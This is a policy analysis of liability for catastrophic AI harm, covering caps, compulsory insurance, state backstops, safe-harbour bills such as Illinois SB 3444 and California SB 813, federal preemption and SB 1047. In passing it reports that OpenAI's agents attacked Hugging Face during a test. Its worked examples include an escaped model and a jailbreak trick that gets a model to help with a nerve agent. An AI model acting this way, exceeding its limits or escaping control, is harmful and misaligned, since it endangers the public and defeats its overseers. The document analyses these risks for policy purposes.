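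The difference in regulation matters more. A nuclear operator needs a federal licence, which the regulator can revoke. Congress was still considering proposals in June, when *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined OpenAI's plan for federal oversight. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) notes that the commitments AI executives signed at the White House in September lack effective enforcement. When Congress capped nuclear liability, it did not have to rely on the fear of damages to keep reactors safe. Capping AI liability today would weaken one of the few legal incentives developers have to make their systems safe.

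Criminal misuse only partly distinguishes AI from nuclear power, because Price-Anderson also provides compensation for victims of nuclear accidents caused by theft or sabotage, including terrorist attacks on plants. But a saboteur has to get past armed guards, while someone misusing a model may need only an internet connection. A strictly liable AI developer would therefore be paying for a much more common kind of crime. An AI law should also let the developer recover its payments from the attacker, as the Paris Convention lets a nuclear operator do when someone deliberately causes an accident.

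### What a cap does to deterrence

The earlier $10 trillion example shows how little a $200 billion cap might achieve. In that example, a $200 million precaution saved a developer with $100 billion only $10 million in expected damages. Under Trout's scheme, with insurance for the full $200 billion and a premium that accurately reflected the risk, the precaution would save $20 million, twice as much but still only a tenth of its cost. The cap would have to reach $2 trillion before the developer paid for the precaution.

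Trout's claim that a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful is therefore doubtful. It holds only if they have run out of worthwhile precautions by that point, and he gives no evidence that they would have. He is probably right that a higher cap would reduce activity, but that is the right response to a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

A cap also removes the liability incentive to limit damage beyond the cap. Suppose a developer could pay for an emergency system that would stop an escaped model after a day instead of a month, reducing the loss from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. Under a $200 billion cap, the developer would owe the same damages with or without the system.

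A cap could deter the richest companies less than ordinary strict liability would. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, is worth well over $1 trillion. If it would otherwise have to pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe, a $200 billion cap would cut its liability by four fifths. Trout's argument that a cap can be set higher than the developer could pay anyway does not apply to a company that large.

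Insurers don't need a cap on the developer's liability, because they can limit their own policies. Germany and Japan both require nuclear operators to have a fixed amount of cover and leave them liable without limit beyond it. A legislature could do the same for AI. Insurers would then know the most they could lose, and a rich developer would still have its own assets at stake. This would not deter a start-up that had nothing beyond its insurance, and it would give investors less encouragement than a cap would.

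CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses but introduce it in stages. That caution seems sensible, because the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 as a ten-year measure to help the new nuclear industry, now runs until 2065. If Congress does cap AI developers' liability, it should subject them to enforceable safety rules in return, because damages up to the cap would not be enough to deter the worst disasters.

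## Compulsory insurance and who would sell it

A court can order a start-up with $5 billion in assets to pay $15 billion, but the victims will collect $5 billion at most. If the start-up also had a $10 billion insurance policy, the victims could collect the whole award. This is the simplest reason for a liability law to require insurance.

Insurance can also make a developer more careful before anything goes wrong, because its annual premium is lower if it can convince the insurer that its models are safe. The insurer could lose $10 billion, so it has good reason to send inspectors. The law has to make the insurance compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against a debt it could escape through bankruptcy.

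As evidence, Trout cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, who examined oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to carry insurance. Small producers did less environmental damage, and they also produced less.

### Cover that rises with a model's capabilities

Weil wants the required amount of insurance to rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), a summary of his February talk at Harvard. Trout says Weil would have the insurer pay only after the developer had used up its own assets, so all of those assets would still be at risk.

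A compulsory insurance law might set the required cover by a model's capabilities, for example $1 billion for a model that can find flaws in ordinary software and $20 billion for one that can guide a novice through making a virus. This would match cover to the danger more closely than a computing threshold does, but somebody would have to measure the capabilities.

The developer is best placed to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but each one it reported would raise its insurance bill, giving it another reason not to look. Insurers have an incentive to find those capabilities but much less access to the models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to the most dangerous ones. Insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk", in the broker's words, quoted by CSIS.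 An insurer could refuse to cover a model it had not tested, but a competitor might win the business by asking fewer questions.

CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risks. These organisations could also decide how much cover a model needs, leaving insurers to set the price. That division makes sense because a model's capabilities mostly determine how bad a disaster could be, while the developer's safeguards affect how likely it is.

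### How an insurer controls risk

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers have several ways to limit it:

- They charge riskier customers higher premiums.
- They leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss.
- They inspect the customer's operations, before and after selling the policy.
- They require particular precautions as a condition of cover.
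- They exclude some kinds of loss altogether.
- They refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms.

Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover for $100 million a year, and an inspector then finds that the developer tests hacking agents on computers that can reach the internet. The insurer could double the premium until the developer fixed the problem, or refuse to cover any loss that began in such a test.

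Exclusions and refusals to pay are a problem in a compulsory scheme because they protect the insurer at the victims' expense. A legislature could forbid exclusions for catastrophic harm. It could also require the insurer to pay the victims first and let it recover the money from the developer afterwards, as some countries do with car insurance.

### When insurance has made industries safer

Trout's test is whether the insurer's efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. American car insurers have a fairly good record. They paid for a research institute that developed crash tests, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. One study found that drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer, although those who agreed were already safer than average.

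Insurance seems to prevent large accidents better than small ones. Studies of pollution cover found that it sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution but reduced disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can learn from small claims as they come in, but a single enormous claim might ruin it, so it has to study large risks in advance.

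Specialist insurers, especially mutuals, are also better at making their customers safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. Its monopoly helps, because an insurer without one may teach its customers to be safer and then lose them to a rival that charges less.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers may not make their clients safer. According to the Institute for Law & AI, cyber insurers assess a new client's security extensively before accepting it. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS describes, found that these checks were shallow and that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They also found that insurers hired lawyers who helped clients conceal damaging information after a breach. Insurers lose money when their clients are held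 liable, and helping to hide evidence can cost them less than preventing the harm.

Trout therefore thinks insurance works best with strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. A negligence rule creates a further problem if one insurer covers the whole industry. If the insurer helped one developer invent a better safeguard, all its other customers might look careless for not using it, so the insurer would be better off keeping the whole industry at the same mediocre standard.

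Insurers also struggle when the harm appears decades later, as it did with asbestos, or when criminals keep changing their methods. A duty to insure is therefore more promising for a model's escape than for a bioweapon attack by someone using a model.

### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout expected insurance to help mainly because developers would have more money at stake. He changed his mind after finding that a single company can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover, which is small compared with the assets of Alphabet or Microsoft. In the $10 trillion example, the $200 million precaution saves the developer $10 million, and another $20 billion of accurately priced cover would raise that saving to only $12 million.

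He now thinks insurance could do more to correct bad judgment. Start-up founders tend to be optimists, competition for customers rewards speed, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. An insurer with billions at risk would have to think about disasters that a developer would rather ignore, and could pay for research that helps all its customers.

Trout would require a few major developers to buy large amounts of cover for catastrophes only, ideally from a single mutual that they owned together. He would forbid pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because they bring in no outside money or independent inspector. He warns against a broad requirement to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves.

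He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. His case for a specialist insurer is persuasive, but a mutual is an odd way to correct overconfidence, because the developers would elect its board and might choose people who shared their optimism.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Frontier developers hold little insurance for their size. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers.

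Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). In its October 2026 prospectus, the company warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

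Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's own money at $131 billion, so Trout's 2025 doubt that the company could survive a $20 billion judgment is out of date. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so victims could not count on the cash still being there after a disaster.

| Amount | |
|---|---|
| Largest limits on specialist AI policies | $25–50 million |
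| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | up to $300 million |
| Damage threshold in California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024 | $500 million |
| Property damage threshold in the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | over $1 billion |
| Most cover one company can buy, by Trout's estimate | about $20 billion |

OpenAI's reported cover would therefore run out before a disaster was large enough to count under either bill. If 5,000 people died, as in the airport example, $300 million would pay $60,000 per death. If each life were valued at $10 million, the families' losses would be $50 billion, two and a half times the most cover any company can buy.

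Insurers are removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurers seeking exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, although AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. A standard generative AI exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. Its publisher confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

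W.R. Berkley proposed some of the broadest exclusion wording, which would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that contain it. A policy with that clause would be almost worthless to an AI developer. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, but Berkley's wording leaves little ambiguity.

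Policies without an AI exclusion may pay when a defective model injures someone or damages property. But Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer's ordinary insurance might therefore pay some compensation to victims of an epidemic but none to victims of a month-long blackout.

A few companies sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a policy since 2018 that pays when a model performs worse than promised. These products mostly suit businesses worried that a chatbot will make mistakes, and would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe.

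### Why catastrophic losses are hard to insure

Insurers normally base their prices on past claims, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from, and even ordinary AI claims vary enormously. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada paid over a chatbot's bad advice with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

Many losses may also happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects ten claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover the claims in more than 499 years out of 500. But if all the companies use the same model and one defect would cause all their losses, there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't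 afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

The largest losses would exceed the industry's capital. Trout puts the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, about a ninth of the $10 trillion catastrophe. Insurers also need that money for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they cover.

Lack of experience is probably the easiest of these problems to overcome. Trout finds that insurers price rare dangers fairly well once they know what to look for, as with nuclear accidents. The September 11 attacks and the pandemic lockdowns caused ruinous losses because insurers had not thought to charge for those risks. People have already thought of AI catastrophe, though probably not of every way it could happen.

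A duty to buy insurance could amount to a ban until insurers are willing to sell it. If a law required $50 billion of cover per developer and the market offered only $20 billion, nobody could legally release a model. A ban might be right for a model too dangerous for anyone to insure, but a legislature should decide that openly instead of letting it depend on how much risk insurers will accept.

### The state as insurer of last resort

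Governments have often covered the part of a risk that private insurers refused. Britain helped set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. The United States created a federal backstop for terrorism losses in 2002. CSIS proposes an AI backstop under which the government would pay only after the industry had absorbed a set amount of losses.

The obvious objection is moral hazard, because a developer that expects the government to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout thinks the worst arrangement is a compensation fund that charges every company the same rate, such as the US oil spill fund, which takes a fixed tax on each barrel however careful the company is. Haykel discusses no-fault compensation schemes for harm by AI agents, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. If developers paid into such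 a scheme at a flat rate, it would not deter carelessness.

Trout proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Suppose the developer in the $10 trillion example pays the first $100 billion of damages, private insurers pay the next $20 billion, and the state covers the rest. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 in 10,000, a fee equal to the state's expected loss would be about $2 billion. The $200 million precaution would halve that chance and save the developer almost $1 billion in fees, so the developer would buy it.

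The fee could deter a developer from risking even human extinction, because the developer would pay it before any catastrophe. It could do so even if the government were unable to pay $10 trillion, which is more than it spends in a year. Trout acknowledges that in these extreme cases the fee is in effect a tax on risk, so Weil's doubts about such a tax apply to it. The state would also have to inspect developers closely enough to notice when they became less careful.

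Politicians would also face pressure to keep the fee low. The US government charges insurers nothing in advance for its terrorism backstop. Its flood insurance programme long charged many homeowners too little for their risk, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. CSIS reports that China's government is openly using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Congress could guard against this pressure by linking the state's fee to the price private insurers charge for the $20 billion of cover below it. A developer that wanted a discount would then have to convince a private insurer with its own money at risk, as well as Congress.

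## Safe harbours and liability shields tied to safety practices

A safe harbour protects a developer that follows stated safety practices from some or all liability. Lawmakers offer this protection to encourage precautions that developers might otherwise skip. A safe harbour usually reduces the money victims can collect, whereas compulsory insurance would increase it.

Anyone drafting a safe harbour has to decide:

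- what the developer must do
- who checks that the developer has done it
- which claims the protection bars
- what conduct loses the protection

A law might require as little as a document on a website, or as much as a month of attacks on the model by outside experts before release.

### Immunity, presumption or evidence

The strength of the protection also varies, and California's SB 813 proposed three different levels in eighteen months. Under state senator Jerry McNerney's original bill, private organisations chosen by the attorney general would certify AI models and applications. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would give immunity from all claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys a certified driving system, notices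 serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care until the claimant produced evidence that it had not. This gave developers very little extra protection, because claimants in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness. A legislature that wanted a stronger presumption could require clear and convincing evidence to rebut it.

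The governor signed an even weaker version on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which makes an audit that follows recognised standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Developers don't have to commission an audit, and the state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for recognising auditors. A jury could already consider industry practice, so the law changes litigation only slightly.

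Suppose a developer with a certificate skips an obvious test and 50 people die. Immunity would end the families' case. Under the presumption, the case would go ahead once the families produced evidence of the skipped test. Under the law California passed, the jury can consider both the developer's audit and the families' evidence of what the developer skipped.

### Protection in return for publication

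Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower federal shield in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It would protect developers from claims over a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, used the model to serve a client. In return, the developer would publish a technical description of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and warn professionals about its known weaknesses.

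Lummis said the shield was not blanket immunity, because professionals would remain responsible for their advice and would have the information to judge the tools they used (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). That is reasonable when a professional can check the output, as a lawyer can check a contract clause, but less so when no professional would spot the mistake. The shield also depends on who used the model rather than who was hurt. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty design for a dam and the dam flooded a town, the townspeople could sue the engineer but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless. The engineer's insurance would probably cover only a small part of the damage.

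Illinois considered a liability shield specifically for catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, would protect companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing from liability for critical harm. It defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

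| Proposal | What the developer does | Who checks | Claims barred | What loses the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Publishes a safety protocol and a report, and follows the protocol before release | A court, after the harm | Critical harm | Intent or recklessness |
| SB 813, as introduced | Obtains a certificate | A private certifier | Injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
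| SB 813, as signed | May commission an audit | A private auditor | None | Nothing to lose |
| RISE Act | Publishes documents and keeps them up to date | A court, after the harm | Errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm |

Only SB 813 became law. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists Lummis's bill as still in committee, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without voting on it.

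### Two hundred deaths under SB 3444

Suppose a developer's published protocol promises to test before release whether users can trick its model into helping with chemical weapons. The developer runs the test using a year-old list of tricks and publishes a summary of the results. A man then uses a newer trick, already well known among researchers, to get help with a nerve agent. He releases the agent in a Chicago station, killing 200 people and himself.

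If each life is worth $10 million, the families have lost $2 billion. They have a good negligence case. A reasonable developer would have updated the list, the attack was foreseeable, and in the man's chat logs the model corrects his method after months of failure.

Under SB 3444, the developer in that case would owe nothing. The attack counts as a critical harm because a chemical weapon killed more than 100 people. The developer was careless but not reckless, since nobody at the company had noticed that the list was out of date. It published both documents and followed its protocol, which required a test but set no standard for its quality.

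The families bear most of the loss. Life insurers, health insurers and public compensation funds pay for some of it, and the attacker's estate is probably empty. The bill protects only companies that train frontier models themselves, so the families could still sue a start-up that had used the developer's model to build the attacker's chatbot carelessly. The start-up would be much smaller than the developer, which has the most money but would be shielded.

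The bill would also have removed the developer's financial reason to fix the problem. Suppose an updated list would have cost $1 million and cut the chance of the attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, reducing expected harm by $2 million. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that kept the old list would expect to pay up to $4 million in damages, so it would buy the update. With the shield, it would expect to pay no damages and could save the $1 million by keeping the old list.

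The threshold works backwards, because it removes liability once the harm is large enough. If the attack had killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the developer could owe $990 million, but one more death would reduce that to zero. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill uses the same threshold, but reaching it increases the developer's liability.

### What counts as following the protocol

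SB 3444 requires a protocol to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer is therefore legally safest if it promises little, because it would lose the shield by running only nineteen of twenty promised tests but keep it by promising five and running them all.

The developer has to follow its protocol only before release. It could promise to watch for suspicious accounts, stop watching a week after launch, and keep its protection unless a court found that stopping was reckless. It would not need new documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

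A developer with a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by agreeing to let a US agency test its models, though the models would not have to pass. Complying with a substantially similar law in another state would also count as complying with the Illinois act. California and New York already require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so several companies would probably have gained the shield for doing what the law already required.

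### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Illinois bills

OpenAI supported SB 3444 and said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Before SB 3444, it had mostly opposed bills that might make it liable, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

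The explanation is more persuasive for the bill's transparency rules than for its immunity. Publishing test results might reduce risk by letting outsiders find mistakes, but a state can require publication without giving up victims' claims in return.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, since reckless developers would still have been liable. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. SB 3261 would have required large developers to write and follow a safety plan capable of preventing unreasonable catastrophic risk, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from deploying a model that posed such a risk.

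SB 3261 offered developers no immunity. Munis reports that it would make them liable for harm to children, but the text as introduced only let the attorney general seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer. A penalty of that size would hardly matter after a $2 billion disaster. The bill might have had a greater effect on ordinary lawsuits, because victims could have cited a breach of the safety plan as evidence of negligence.

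Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. That is strict liability, but her objection also has force if the usual standard is negligence, because families would have to prove recklessness instead of just carelessness, as they do today.

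Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). As Wisor described it, the question did not mention safety conditions, so the poll is weaker evidence of opinion on a shield tied to safety practices than on immunity in general.

Anthropic's preferred bill had no recorded vote by mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 instead, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law mirrors those in California and New York, according to the Daily Herald. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

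### Whether the bargain can work

The best argument for a safe harbour is that under negligence law, a developer learns what it should have done only after a disaster. A jury that has heard about 200 deaths may struggle to believe that the precautions were reasonable. Suppose a useful model carries $100 million of expected harm even with proper care, and juries wrongly find one careful developer in five negligent. The developer then expects to pay $20 million despite having done everything right. Fear of that liability may lead it to hold the model back, and clear rules would remove the fear.

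Liability protection could also reward developers for precautions they would not otherwise take. Supporters of SB 813, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill's predictability but warned lawmakers to be careful about who would do the certifying.

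The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that certifiers competing for customers may lower their standards to attract them. The attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan. The signed version handles this better. Auditors can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but payment can't depend on the result.

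Standards can also go out of date while a certificate remains valid, and a developer with full immunity has little financial reason to look for dangers that emerge after certification. The committee added that companies using a certified model would have a reason not to examine it, because ignorance would help them show that any harm was unintentional.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also opposed the original version of SB 813, partly because its independence rules would keep companies out of the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, argued that developers could already cite compliance with a good standard in court, and that under existing law people harmed under a bad standard could still sue. Their position is the most convincing for catastrophic harm. Developers' limited assets already weaken deterrence in such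 cases, so a legislature should not give up the remaining deterrence in exchange for a certificate that a jury could consider as evidence anyway.

### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress has offered companies a liability shield for mass-casualty events before. After September 11, makers of security equipment feared that lawsuits over a single undetected bomb could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection from lawsuits over an act of terrorism that the department formally recognises.

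The protection has two levels. A company with a designation owes no more than the insurance the department has required it to carry, and owes no punitive damages. A company that also earns a certification is presumed immune, and claimants can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's application.

The certification is at least as generous to a careless company as SB 3444, but the department first examines whether the technology works, how large the liability risk is, and whether the company would sell it without protection. The insurance requirement also means that people harmed by a designated product would get some money, while victims in the Chicago case would get nothing from the developer.

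The more important difference is the technology's purpose. Airport scanners are meant to prevent attacks, so a liability shield that leads to more scanners in airports may save lives even if some are faulty. A frontier model may help defenders against an attack, but it could also be the source of one. The SAFETY Act covers only technology designed or acquired specifically to counter terrorism. That could include an AI system that screens orders for dangerous DNA, but probably not the general-purpose model it is built on.

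Courts have barely tested the act. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that the act protected it because its security contractor held a designation, although the department had not recognised the shooting as terrorism. MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

### Federal preemption as a shield

Congress could also protect developers without requiring any precautions, by preempting, or overriding, the state tort law that victims rely on. If it created no federal right to sue in place of that law, developers would in effect be immune.

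In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* argues that the ban would have blocked suits by people whom AI had injured or defrauded, and by the families of people it had killed. It could well have done so, though this was not certain, because the House text exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

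Whether a federal safety law blocks state tort claims depends heavily on its exact words. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices barred most tort claims over devices that federal regulators had approved. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not bar tort claims. And in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed punitive damages for plutonium contamination even though states could not regulate nuclear safety.

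Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and would restrict state law for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the restriction reaches only laws written for frontier models, a negligence claim should survive, because negligence law applies to everyone. A state statute making frontier developers strictly liable would be much more vulnerable. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

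The fate of tort claims is even less certain under the Senate draft of September 2026, which would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text when Stan described its terms. They were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

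If state claims survived, victims could use a breach of a federal duty of care as evidence of negligence. But the draft would also let the government block unsafe releases, and a developer might argue that a model the government had chosen not to block was safe enough.

A savings clause, which expressly preserves tort claims, would not completely rule out that argument. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose other restraints. The statute had a savings clause, but the Court held that it did not protect claims that conflicted with federal policy. Senator Blackburn's March draft has a broad savings clause, and Barnes & Thornburg expect it to leave considerable room for general state law. Congress could give victims more certainty by stating that federal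 permission to release a model is no defence to a tort claim.

### After the November 2026 elections

The 2026 midterms made a federal shield less likely. Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, by the count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They will control both chambers from January 2027, so they can stop any bill that would eliminate state tort claims. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

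Democrats will find it harder to pass a liability law of their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least five Republicans would have to support it. President Trump could then veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the possibility of a veto to favour light regulation. WilmerHale calculates that Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override him.

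A compromise might trade preemption for a federal right to sue. Trahan has worked on both parts. She co-wrote the Great American AI Act draft and later released the CLAIM Act draft, which would make developers easier to sue. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. For now, someone harmed by a frontier model would still rely mainly on state tort law.

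## The liability provisions of California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to strengthen state law in 2024 with SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February, and both chambers passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, but later bills borrowed its thresholds and the idea of requiring developers to publish a safety protocol.

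LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that legislators kept amending the bill until August 22, so some of the best-known objections concern wording that was no longer in it at the final vote.

### Which models and harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

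The bill defined critical harm as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that had limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it
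- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not say how many deaths counted as mass casualties, so a court might have had to decide whether 20 were enough. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion would have protected a developer whose model repeated textbook material, but probably not one whose model found the mistake in an attacker's experiment.

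### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In June 2024, the bill required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In August, legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk.

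Reasonable assurance is a phrase from auditing, where it means high but not absolute confidence. It has no settled meaning in tort law, whereas reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard. Suppose a developer's model passes every biological test that experts recommend, but the experts admit that the tests would miss some dangers. A terrorist then uses the model to make a virus. Under the June version's reasonable assurance standard, the state could argue that tests with known gaps never gave that assurance. Under the final version's reasonable care standard, the developer could answer that no reasonable company would have tested more, though the state might still argue that a reasonable company would have delayed the release.

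One potentially stricter clause banned developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The clause did not mention care, so the state could have argued that even a careful developer violated it by missing a danger.

The ban also did not apply to models that a developer was only training or evaluating, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. But before training began, a developer had to secure the model, write a protocol and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have based a case on those duties.

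### Penalties and court orders

Only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

If such a model had contributed to the 200 deaths in the Chicago example, the $10 million penalty would have been 0.5% of the $2 billion loss. The attorney general could also have sought uncapped monetary damages, and punitive damages under California's usual test. According to the Assembly committee, the June version provided damages for "persons aggrieved". The final text did not specify who would receive them.

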